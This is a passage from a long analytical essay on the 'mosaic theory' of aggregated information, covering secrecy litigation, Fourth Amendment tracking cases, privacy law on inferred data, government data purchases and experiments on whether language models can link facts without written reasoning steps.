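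Tatel would have sent the case back so the government could explain the danger for each detainee or each reasonably defined category. He thought the government might succeed with places of arrest, which could reveal something about investigators' methods. He therefore came close to asking the four questions, and his dissent shows that a judge can ask them without rejecting the mosaic theory.

### The split over deportation hearings

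Another dispute concerned deportation hearings, which had usually been open to the public. On 21 September 2001 Michael Creppy, the chief immigration judge, closed all "special interest" hearings, which involved people who the Attorney General thought might have links to terrorism or know something about it. A 2003 case note in a Tulane University law journal, *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft*, adds that officials could not even confirm that such a case was on the schedule. Newspapers challenged the order in two federal appeals courts, which reached opposite conclusions about six weeks apart.

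Both courts applied a test from a 1980 Supreme Court case about a murder trial. Under that test, the public has a First Amendment right to attend a type of proceeding if it has a history of openness and openness helps it work well. The government then needs a compelling reason to close the proceeding and must close no more of it than necessary.

In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit held that the newspapers had such a right. It accepted that terrorists might piece together harmless details and that the government had a compelling interest in preventing this. But it found the blanket order far too broad, since immigration judges could seal sensitive evidence case by case. To deport Rabih Haddad, the man in the case, for overstaying his tourist visa, the government had to prove only that he had received a visa, that it had expired and that he was still in the country. The government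 later admitted that nothing disclosed at his first three hearings, all closed, had threatened national security.

Like the critics, the Sixth Circuit could see no limit to the mosaic argument. It said the government could use the argument to close any public hearing, including a criminal trial.

The Third Circuit's *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft* (2002) reached the opposite conclusion. The majority thought the history of open deportation hearings was too weak to create a constitutional right. It also held that judges had to consider the harms of openness before deciding whether any right existed. As evidence of those harms, it relied on a declaration by Dale Watson, the FBI's counterterrorism chief, who warned that an open hearing could reveal what the government did not know. In the Detroit case, the government's lawyers gave the example of a man who was helping to plan an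 attack. If the evidence against him omitted the attack, his associates could infer that investigators hadn't discovered it.

Watson also argued against deciding case by case, because immigration judges might not recognise the dangerous details. In its account of the ruling, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002) described the opposing view that judges could seal records when a particular case required it. The Third Circuit acknowledged that Watson's fears were "to some degree speculative", but declined to investigate them because they seemed credible. Pozen called this perhaps the most egregious use of the mosaic theory, since the court approved closing every special interest hearing without examining what any particular one would reveal.

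The two courts disagreed more about who had to prove what than about whether terrorists can combine facts. The Sixth Circuit found a right to attend, so the government had to justify each closure, and a general fear of mosaics wasn't enough. The Third Circuit found no such right, so a credible fear was enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the newspapers' appeal in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft, Attorney General* (2003), which left both rulings in place.

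### Can an agency name the picture safely?

Saying publicly what picture the facts form could reveal the secret, but a judge can read the explanation in private, as Tatel suggested for the detainees. Private review still carries a risk of leaks. The Department of Justice guide to FOIA cites an appeals court's view that a leak is less likely, and easier to trace, if judges examine fewer documents. This is a reason to give the judge a short explanation of the danger, which the judge could often assess without reading the whole file.

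The government also says that judges lack the expertise to assess these claims, which is partly right. A judge has no independent way of knowing what al-Qaeda knew in 2002 or how it would have reacted to a list of names. But checking whether a conclusion follows from stated facts takes much less expertise. If Watson had listed the facts he thought terrorists already had, a judge could have followed most of the remaining steps. Pozen similarly asked why a court should be less able than anyone else to see the mosaic.

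Sometimes even the agency can't identify a specific combination, and is worried about ones that nobody has foreseen. The worry is reasonable, because Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables surprised officials. However, an official who can't say what a document might reveal has no special knowledge about that document for a judge to defer to. The agency would need evidence about a whole class of documents, such as a record of adversaries exploiting similar lists. FOIA allows for this kind of evidence, since Tatel cites a rule that lets agencies withhold a category of records if the circumstances it covers typically support an exemption. The FBI's Operation Mosaic could have provided such evidence if the bureau had published a success rate.

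### Comparing inferences with and without the document

Finding out what a document adds requires comparing what an adversary could infer with and without it. Human experts are poorly suited to this because they can't forget a document once they have read it. An agency could use two separate teams, but they might differ in skill. The same reasoning model can start afresh each time, so it can attempt the task many times both with and without the document.

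In principle, a court could use this to test a mosaic claim. The agency would first write down the protected conclusion and the facts it thinks an adversary has. The model would then answer an open question, such as where a battalion is going, with those facts alone and with the disputed document added. The document's contribution is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share of runs that reach the protected conclusion without the document and *p*₁ is the share with it.

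Suppose the army at Fort Alder, the invented base from the earlier example, wants to withhold its tender for air freight to a northern airfield. The model receives the canteen contract, the staff newsletter and the job advertisement, along with several thousand unrelated documents. It names the airfield as the battalion's destination in 4 of 100 runs without the tender and 61 of 100 with it. That difference of 57 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, would strongly support the army's claim. If the results were 58 and 61, the secret would already be fairly easy to infer and the tender would add little. If they were 4 and 5, the army would have to explain what the model was missing.

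A model that infers a secret deployment from every air freight tender would be right about Fort Alder but useless to an enemy. A fair test would therefore also count wrong answers, by including bases with no deployment and runs in which the added document is an ordinary tender from elsewhere.

Parts of this method appear in earlier work. Klein proposed a similar exercise with human experts, and Huang and colleagues corrected for the guesses their model would have made anyway.

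The method could also help answer some of Tatel's questions. He complained that Reynolds hadn't explained whether dates of arrest would be dangerous without places of arrest, or whether names would be dangerous without either. A model could try each combination. If Tatel's Detroit example described the real investigation, adding the list of detainees would make the model's answer less accurate.

The results would depend heavily on the facts the agency supplied. An agency could assume an unrealistically well-informed adversary, or use its knowledge of the answer to choose a small set of documents that point to it. The judge could ask for a larger and more realistic collection, but nobody outside al-Qaeda could list everything it knew about its members. The model may also have learned the secret in training, in which case it would succeed without the document, and the document would wrongly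 appear to add nothing.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If the model reaches the secret from a realistic file, an adversary probably could too, but if it fails, an adversary with more information or a better model might still succeed. An agency could always argue this after a failure, so the test wouldn't make mosaic claims fully falsifiable. But it would put pressure on the agency to say what extra fact or ability the adversary would need, and a judge could consider whether that was plausible.

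Testing documents one at a time can also mislead. If two unreleased documents both name the airfield, removing either one from the full file changes almost nothing, so both would look harmless. The army would have to test them together, and 20 documents have more than a million combinations. If two documents reveal the secret only as a pair, the first one requested would pass and the second would fail. A document's result therefore depends on what the government has already released.

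The protected conclusion would have to stay on a secure system, and the requester's lawyers might not be allowed to check how the agency had set up the test. The volume of work is another obstacle. In *FOIA's Future*, Baron and Wilczek (2026) report that federal agencies received more than 1.5 million FOIA requests in the 2024 fiscal year, and argue for using AI to speed up searches and redaction. Even with such help, careful comparisons would probably make most sense for the few documents disputed in court.

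The test would not cover every reason for secrecy, either. The D.C. Circuit also feared that terrorists would intimidate detainees whose names became public. Terrorists would need only a name to do that, so a model's skill at combining facts would not matter.

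## The privacy case for limiting what may be assembled and inferred about people

Harmless records can together reveal someone's illness, religion or love affair, just as harmless documents can together reveal an army's plans. The police and companies often combine such records. Defence lawyers eventually used the intelligence agencies' mosaic argument against the state. Privacy scholars and European judges have since applied similar reasoning to companies, and some of them want to limit inference itself.

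### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in 1989, in a case about a criminal record. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the rap sheets (records of arrests, charges and convictions) of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania crime commission had reported that gangsters dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after their subjects died but withheld the one for Charles Medico, who was still alive.

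In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold Charles Medico's rap sheet from journalists. The journalists had argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect, because most facts on a rap sheet are already public somewhere, in police arrest logs or court files of convictions. Justice Stevens replied that there was a "vast difference" between a computerised summary and records that someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files". Until somebody made that search, the facts were protected by what he called practical obscurity, the effort it takes to find and join scattered public facts.

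This right against the state began, oddly, with the Department of Justice defending Medico's privacy by refusing to give his rap sheet to reporters investigating corruption. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule for rap sheets was too sweeping. He imagined a candidate for Congress recently convicted of tax fraud, whose record voters would have good reason to see.

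Practical obscurity also depends entirely on how hard records are to search. A county that puts its court files online removes that obscurity without changing any law. Judges then have to decide whether people should keep as much privacy as older technology happened to give them.

### The mosaic argument against the police

In 2005 investigators hid a GPS tracker on a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of running a cocaine ring. The tracker recorded the car's movements for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. The investigators had a warrant, but they installed the tracker a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply. The prosecution therefore had to argue that the investigators had not needed one.

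The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court had held that using a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search, since anyone may watch a car go by. The prosecution argued that using the tracker was not a search for the same reason.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see Jones drive to the shops, but the chance that a stranger would see every journey for a month was "essentially nil". Jones had therefore not exposed the whole of his movements to anyone. The journeys also revealed more together than they did separately. One trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. A month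 of data can also show what a person never does, such as go to church.

Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee* on the difference between scattered and compiled facts. For the mosaic theory itself he cited *CIA v. Sims*, including the line about what "may seem trivial to the uninformed". Judge Haynsworth had written that line in 1972 to explain why courts should defer to the CIA, and Ginsburg used it to help explain why the police needed a warrant. The government, which had argued in *Sims* that a university's name was sensitive because of what it might help someone discover, argued in *Maynard* that a month of journeys was no more private than each journey on its own.

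The Supreme Court reviewed the decision in *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but the majority opinion relied on the investigators' physical interference with the car. Five justices, in two concurrences, would have called long-term tracking a search even without that interference. Together with *Maynard*, these opinions left three different tests.

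| Opinion | When a series of observations becomes a search | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ginsburg in *Maynard* | When no stranger would in practice have seen all of it | Should a court imagine one stranger, or everyone who saw part of it? |
| Alito in *Jones*, for four justices | When the police do more than society expects for that kind of crime | Most people know little about how the police investigate crimes |
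| Sotomayor in *Jones* | When the government can learn about people's beliefs and habits more or less at will | How easy does it have to be? |

### Kerr's objections

The difficulties in the table come from *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, an article published later in 2012 by Orin Kerr, a legal scholar then at George Washington University. Courts had always examined an investigation one step at a time, asking whether opening a bag or entering a room was a search. Under the mosaic theory, courts would ask whether many steps that are not searches individually amount to one when taken together. Kerr thought that courts should reject the theory, largely because nobody could say how to add the steps together.

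He asked first how long the surveillance must last. Alito wrote that 28 days was surely too long, but he gave no reason and did not say whether 14 days would be. Duration is also hard to measure, because if a tracker switches on for one hour a day over 28 days, a court could count that as 28 days of surveillance or as 28 hours.

A court would also have to choose which methods to count. Investigators had followed Jones in person, filmed the door of his nightclub and obtained four months of records showing which phone masts his mobile had used. Each method might be acceptable for a week, but it's unclear whether using all three in the same week would count as one week of surveillance or three.

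Kerr's third question was which data to group together, and at what point. Alito and Sotomayor wrote about police who "catalogue" or "aggregate" movements, which suggests that the harm comes from compiling data. If so, the police might be free to collect records as long as they never combine them. The answer is even less clear if a company compiles the records and the police only analyse them.

Police officers would also find the rule hard to follow. They have to know before they act whether they need a warrant, but under the mosaic theory the ninth day of watching someone might make the first eight unlawful. Officers routinely use methods that aren't searches to gather enough evidence for a warrant, so the theory could penalise careful preliminary work.

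One reply is that people do care about quantity, even if it is hard to measure. David Gray and Danielle Citron, in *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), describe the theory as holding that people can reasonably expect privacy in certain quantities of information even if they expect none in the individual pieces. Someone who doesn't mind a neighbour seeing them leave for work may object strongly if the neighbour writes down the time every day for a year. This example shows that Kerr's questions are worth answering, but it doesn't answer them.

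Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, and three colleagues tried to answer the question about time by measuring. As he explained in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), they used research on machine learning to ask whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, when a mosaic forms. Experiments with phone data suggest that the accuracy of guesses about a person can jump at certain points. In one, guesses about a person's ethnicity hardly improved for five weeks, then improved sharply, and did so again after 28 weeks. Guesses about the identity of a person's partner improved sharply after only five days.

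These results support the idea of a threshold, but one that varies with what is being inferred. Three weeks of tracking would have been enough for the police to infer someone's partner but not their ethnicity. The thresholds also depend on the algorithm, and a better algorithm might need less data, so a court that set a five-day limit in 2014 would have had to keep revising it.

### From seven days to two hours

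The Supreme Court set a partial limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained phone-mast records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

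Lower courts then had to decide how far the reasoning went. Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) gives a simple version of the theory, in which tracking a car for three months might require a warrant although tracking it for three minutes would not. Tokson was responding to Kerr's observation that courts had split over whether to accept the theory. Cameras outside homes were a typical problem. A federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in 2018 that the police could film a man's back yard without a warrant, but one in Massachusetts ruled in 2019 that they needed one to film the front of a woman's house for months. An appeals court later reversed the Massachusetts decision, though its judges split evenly on whether the filming was a search.

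In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court settled the question about time for phone location data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after apparently talking on a phone outside. The police got a warrant that required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres. Google first supplied an hour of data on 19 unnamed users, then two hours on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

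The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* also supported the government and argued that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument. She wrote that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be revealing, and that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on the police learning some minimum amount. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that the location data was Chatrie's own property.

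Kagan's objections to a time limit are similar to Kerr's. She asked whether a six-hour limit would start again after a half-hour break, and whether state and federal investigators would each get their own six hours. Kerr had used such puzzles to argue that courts shouldn't add up surveillance at all, while Kagan concluded from them that a warrant is generally necessary no matter how short the period.

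The figures in the opinion support her argument. Phone masts recorded Carpenter's location about 101 times a day, while Google recorded its users' locations about 720 times a day. A seven-day limit designed for phone-mast records would allow the police about seven times as many location points from Google, and those points would be far more precise.

*Chatrie* protects more data than the mosaic theory would, since it covers even one hour of data. But aggregation still matters to the reasoning. Kagan was concerned that the police could choose any two hours from a record of everywhere a person had been, so the danger came from the size of the database they could access, regardless of what they took from it.

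Kerr's questions about methods and types of data are still open. In dissent, Justice Alito asked why bank records, which can show donations and visits to doctors, should have less protection than location data. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and noted that one company often holds several of these and has reasons to combine them. The majority limited its ruling to location data. The purchases that suggested, in Patil and colleagues' example, that John was worried about his heart would still fall under older rulings that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business.

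### Consent and sensitive data

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Companies have to follow privacy statutes, most of which require them to tell people what data they collect and to offer some choice about it. Many of these laws also give extra protection to sensitive data, such as facts about health or religion. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) argues that inference undermines both kinds of protection.

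He argues that consent fails because people agree to share one fact and the company derives another. A shopper who joins a loyalty scheme knows that the supermarket will record her groceries, but she can't know what it will infer from them. The supermarket may not know either, since a later model might find new patterns. The category of sensitive data fails because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. A person's diet may suggest their religion, and their purchases may suggest an illness.

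Solove's main example is the American retailer Target. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times* that Target had identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. In the best-known part of the story, a father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant.

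This story may be weak evidence. The account of the father came from an unnamed employee, and Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but did not say which. Target's statistician described a method of comparing other customers' purchases with those of women who had told the shop their due dates, but the article gives no figures for how often the model was right.

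We can learn little from a striking success without such figures. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 women who shop at a branch are pregnant, and that a model flags 80% of them and 5% of the others. It finds 160 pregnant women and wrongly flags 490 who are not, so its precision is about 25%, meaning that about three in four flags are wrong. The branch could still produce several stories like the father's, and most of the errors would go unnoticed because few people complain about an irrelevant coupon.

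Solove also cites research that inferred people's race from their Facebook likes 95% of the time and their political party 85% of the time. The figures match those in a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski and two colleagues, which measured only how often a model, given one person from each of two groups, could tell who belonged to which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's scores don't measure how many guesses would be right in a population where the trait is rare.

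Solove's argument about consent doesn't depend on inferences being highly accurate, though. A woman whom a shop wrongly labels as pregnant never agreed to that label, and it could harm her if the shop sold it to an employer or insurer. Poor accuracy would weaken his argument about sensitive data more, because if most inferences from groceries are poor, there is less reason to treat grocery purchases like medical records.

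He thinks lawmakers face a problem whether or not they recognise inferences. If the law ignores inferences, a company can avoid the rules on health data by collecting shopping data and inferring people's health from it. If the law covers them, shopping data counts as health data, and so does almost everything else. Critics of official secrecy had made much the same objection to the mosaic theory.

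### Inferred data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, including data on health, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly enough to include inferred information.

In the leading case, C-184/20, a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of any spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of this online. One director refused to file a declaration. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but a reader could usually infer it from the two names. In August 2022 the Court ruled that data fall into a special category if someone can work out a protected trait from them by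 "comparison or deduction". It also held that publishing partners' names online went further than fighting corruption required.

The inference from two names is short and fairly reliable. Later cases tested weaker ones:

- **Visits to websites.** In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that records of someone's visits to, say, a dating site for gay people can be special-category data even if the conclusion is wrong and Meta never meant to draw it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition can cover the whole set.
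- **Orders for medicines.** In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that a customer's online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if no prescription is necessary. The customer might be buying it for someone else, but a certain degree of probability was enough.

Under the second ruling, John's order for a blood pressure monitor might well count as health data even if he bought it for his mother. That makes the law hard to evade but leaves its limits vague. Cough medicine clearly suggests an illness and a lemon barely does, but none of these rulings sets a threshold for how probable an inference must be.

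The European Commission considered a narrower rule that would have protected only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. The rule appeared in a draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The draft leaked in November 2025, and the Commission dropped the rule from the proposal it published later that month. The rule would have been easier to apply, but it would also have let companies openly collect ordinary data and infer sensitive traits from them, which is what Solove fears.

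### Limits on volume and use

Some rules limit how much data an organisation may transfer, or what it may do with the data, without deciding which facts are sensitive. One example is the US Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of data about Americans.

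| Type of data | The rule applies above |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Certain other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain personal identifiers linked to each other | 100,000 people |

The details show that the drafters considered aggregation. A dataset containing several types of data is subject to the lowest threshold for any of those types, and sellers have to add up their transactions with the same buyer over twelve months. Anonymised and encrypted data count too, so nobody has to guess what else the buyer knows. Location data from certain government sites has no minimum threshold.

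Ashby and colleagues reported the complaint that rules based on quantity alone are unsound, which applies here. A year of one senator's movements could be more damaging than a day's data from 2,000 phones, but only the phone data count as bulk data if the senator's data do not come from a listed site and the seller does not link them to a government official. A buyer could also collect data from 1,000 devices from each of ten unrelated brokers without any pair of companies crossing the threshold, although the rule separately forbids deliberate evasion. Still, a compliance officer can count devices, whereas almost nobody could predict what 1,000 location histories might reveal.

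European law has moved towards limiting how data is used. In another case against Meta, brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a social network may not combine all the personal data it obtains to target advertising without any limit on time or type of data. This rule restricts aggregation even if no single item is sensitive.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using systems that use faces or other biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. The ban doesn't apply to systems that make the same inferences from shopping data.

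### Data the government buys

The American bulk data rule limits sales to foreign adversaries but not to the American government. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, federal agencies read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant only when they compel a company to hand over data, so they can buy similar data without one. The news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

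Much of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over this practice. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its models for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, and its chief technology officer said the law and the department's policies already barred such surveillance. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and the company sued. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies.

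The disagreement is partly about what counts as surveillance. The Pentagon does not include buying data, so both sides could oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about a model that searches purchased records for likely protesters. Just Security reports that OpenAI, one of the eight companies, said its agreement also banned mass domestic surveillance. Such a ban means little unless the parties agree on whether it covers purchased data.

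A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies contains something like a mosaic test. It calls for extra care with a purchased dataset that has a "substantial" volume of information identifying Americans, or more than a minimal volume of data on activities that reveal a person's "pattern of life". But each agency decides for itself whether a dataset meets the test. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

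Language models need less orderly data than earlier tools did. Older software usually linked records through a shared name or phone number. A model can also read messages and reports that contain no such identifier and answer questions about the people in them, probably at much lower cost. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how this could weaken rules on communications that agencies have already intercepted. One rule requires agencies to replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants a name has to make a formal request. A model might infer the name from the rest of the report without a request.

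Under another rule, when an analyst searches intercepted messages for a particular American, the system records the name or email address the analyst typed. If the analyst instead asks a model who is organising a protest, the model might find the same person without anyone entering an identifier. Just Security's article doesn't document a case of this, and its author works with the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance laws. But the gap follows from the rule itself, because the system records only identifiers that an analyst types.

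Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, also thinks these rules fit models badly, but draws a different conclusion. The rules divide intelligence work into collecting, retaining, searching and sharing records. Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that a model doesn't hold records in this sense, because training turns documents into billions of numerical weights that capture patterns across all of them.

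He considers what happens when an agency further trains a model on its own files about Americans. Interim guidance from November 2024 requires the agency to follow its usual rules. Under the Defense Department's version of those rules, an agency may generally keep unreviewed information about Americans for no more than five years. If one training document reaches that limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model, since there is no reliable way to remove one document's influence. Under the guidance, a prompt also counts as a search of the training files, although the model does not look anything up in them.

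Buying a finished commercial model is much simpler, because the guidance doesn't count the purchase as collecting the training data, provided the agency can't access that data in its original form. Feldman worries that agencies will therefore depend on commercial models they can't inspect. He wants lighter duties for models that demonstrably do not reproduce their training documents, and proposes that compliance depend on "what the user sees".

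Feldman is right that a duty to delete one document makes little sense for a set of weights. But his solution mainly addresses models that repeat what they have read, rather than models that draw inferences from it. The model in *Connecting the Dots* worked out that an unnamed city was Paris from documents that never said so. A model trained on intelligence files could pass every test for memorised text and still have learned a conclusion about someone that no file contains. Judging only what the user sees could also miss compositional leakage, because an analyst can ask for one harmless answer at a time.

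The two authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Just Security's example, a model searches a separate store of messages, and Feldman accepts that the existing rules can work for such systems. An agency could log the analyst's question and every message the model opened. An auditor could then see that a question about protests had led the model to read one American's email. The log would be less useful for a model that had learned the messages' contents in training.

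### Who would enforce a limit on inference

In American criminal cases, judges enforce the Fourth Amendment mainly by excluding evidence. This protects people only if there is a trial, and even then not always. The Supreme Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, and even if it was invalid, prosecutors may be able to use the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Someone who appears on a watchlist because of purchased data may never face a trial or learn that the data existed.

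Under the GDPR, European regulators can demand documents from companies and fine them up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for serious breaches. But the law does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it would not usually stop someone from using a model at home to guess whether a neighbour was ill.

An American law against such guesses would also face free-speech objections. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches. The law restricted the sale and use of those records for marketing. A law against drawing conclusions from lawfully obtained facts would probably be harder to defend.

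Even a willing regulator would have trouble detecting a breach. A sale of data leaves a contract and a payment, and a database search usually leaves a log, but an inference may leave no record. A shop that infers a customer is pregnant can give her a score on an unnamed scale and show her different products without writing "pregnant" anywhere. An analyst who has guessed a masked name can look for another reason to investigate that person and record only that one.

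Regulators can sometimes detect the use of an inference instead. They could create two sets of fictitious customers who differ only in whether they buy unscented lotion and vitamins, and check whether the shop sends them different offers. This could work for a company that applies the same automatic procedure to millions of people, but it would reveal little about an employer who looks up a single applicant. Limits on bulk transfers, access to databases and specific uses are therefore easier to enforce than a general limit on what anyone may infer.

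### The cost to journalism and research

Reporters also assemble scattered facts about people. In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained a file of more than 50 billion location records from the phones of over 12 million Americans. Its journalists identified individuals by linking phones to homes and workplaces, which showed how exposed everyone in the file was. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used leaked and purchased phone and travel records to name Russian agents who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. A strict ban on assembling or inferring such facts would have prohibited both investigations.

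The GDPR requires EU countries to provide exemptions for journalism where necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. But reporters also need public sources, and privacy rulings can restrict access to them. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' true owners. The Court accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups had a legitimate interest in the registers, but they now had to request access. Requests take time and may reveal whom they are investigating.

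Researchers sometimes infer sensitive facts about people in order to protect them. American lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants about their race, which makes it hard to discover whether lenders charge some groups more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has therefore estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. In 2013 the bureau and the Department of Justice accused the lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. Critics disputed the accuracy of the estimates. A complete ban on inferring race would have prevented the bureau from making them, even though it wanted to compare groups and had no interest in any particular borrower's race.

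## Whether reasoning in steps adds inferential power

Suppose a language model correctly names the anonymous nurse from the earlier example, who works nights and keeps a greyhound. The answer would look the same however the model reached it. The model may have seen the nurse's name next to the same details in its training data, searched the web and found a captioned photograph from a greyhound club, or had only the blog and a staff list and ruled out the other names one at a time.

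How to prevent similar inferences depends on what made this one possible. Removing a page from the training data helps if the model memorised the name, and taking down the photograph helps if the model found it online. Limiting how long the model may reason helps only if it needed the reasoning to reach its conclusion.

To measure what reasoning contributes, researchers have to give the same model the same question and the same information, and vary only the number of reasoning steps. Many comparisons between an old model and a new one don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the new model has usually also learned more facts. Comparisons between a chatbot and an agent that can search the web don't isolate it either, because the agent can look up more information.

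### Linking two invented facts

The simplest chain of reasoning joins two facts through something they share. If Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing.

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 such couples and birthplaces, so the answers could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on these facts. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and a couple's marriage and the spouse's birthplace were always in separate documents. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included answers to the two-hop question, with and without written steps, to teach the models how to answer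 such questions. The test used the other 243 couples, for which the training data included only the separate facts.

The models could recall the individual facts. They also did well on the two-hop questions if they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For two of the models, the researchers could also check the probability the model gave to the right answer. Throughout training, it was about the same as for a randomly chosen answer.

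The written steps caused this gap, since each model had the same knowledge from training in both conditions and could not search the web.

The researchers tried two repairs, and neither worked. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so if it retrieves Hay's name in a late layer, it can't look up a birthplace stored in an early one. The researchers therefore forced one model to store the marriages in earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones. In a separate attempt, they rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse internally.

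They tentatively suggest that the model learns Hay's name in two unconnected roles, as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. The internal form that produces the name as an answer may be useless for looking up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

The failure also turned out to depend on where the facts came from.

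| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop answers without written steps |
| --- | --- |
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, together in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, the other known from its original training | About 20% right |

In the prompt test, the researchers mixed the two facts with facts about ten other couples and did no fine-tuning. For the last row of the table, they taught a model, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. The model had learned only about 65% of the real facts it needed, so 20% is nearly a third of the most it could have achieved.

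### What follows for facts in a prompt

If someone pastes the four Fort Alder documents into a prompt, the model can read about the battalion and the airfield there and doesn't have to retrieve each separately from memory. Turning off the model's chain of thought would make the inference less reliable but would probably not prevent it.

This gives some support to the idea behind classification by compilation. The models in the experiment recalled each fact almost perfectly but could not connect the facts without writing out the steps. Putting the same facts side by side was enough for the models to make some of the connections. A collection can therefore reveal more than its parts, even to a reader who has memorised every part.

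In the opposite case, as in Feldman's example, an intelligence agency trains a model on its own files. If the model learned a name from one file and an address from another, it might not connect them until someone let it write out its reasoning steps.

Many inferences about people fall between these cases because they combine one new fact with common knowledge. A model's training data would cover what a blood pressure monitor is for, but not that John bought one. The Scala test also combines a new fact with common knowledge, and the model sometimes passed it without writing out any steps.

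The text between the facts also matters. When Balesni and colleagues inserted remarks about a couple's height and love of climbing between the two facts in a training document, accuracy hardly changed. When they inserted facts about ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance. A long file about many similar people may therefore protect them a little better than a short one, at least from a model that answers immediately.

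### Later tests of latent reasoning

These experiments used older models, and newer ones do better at latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested models on facts they already knew. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

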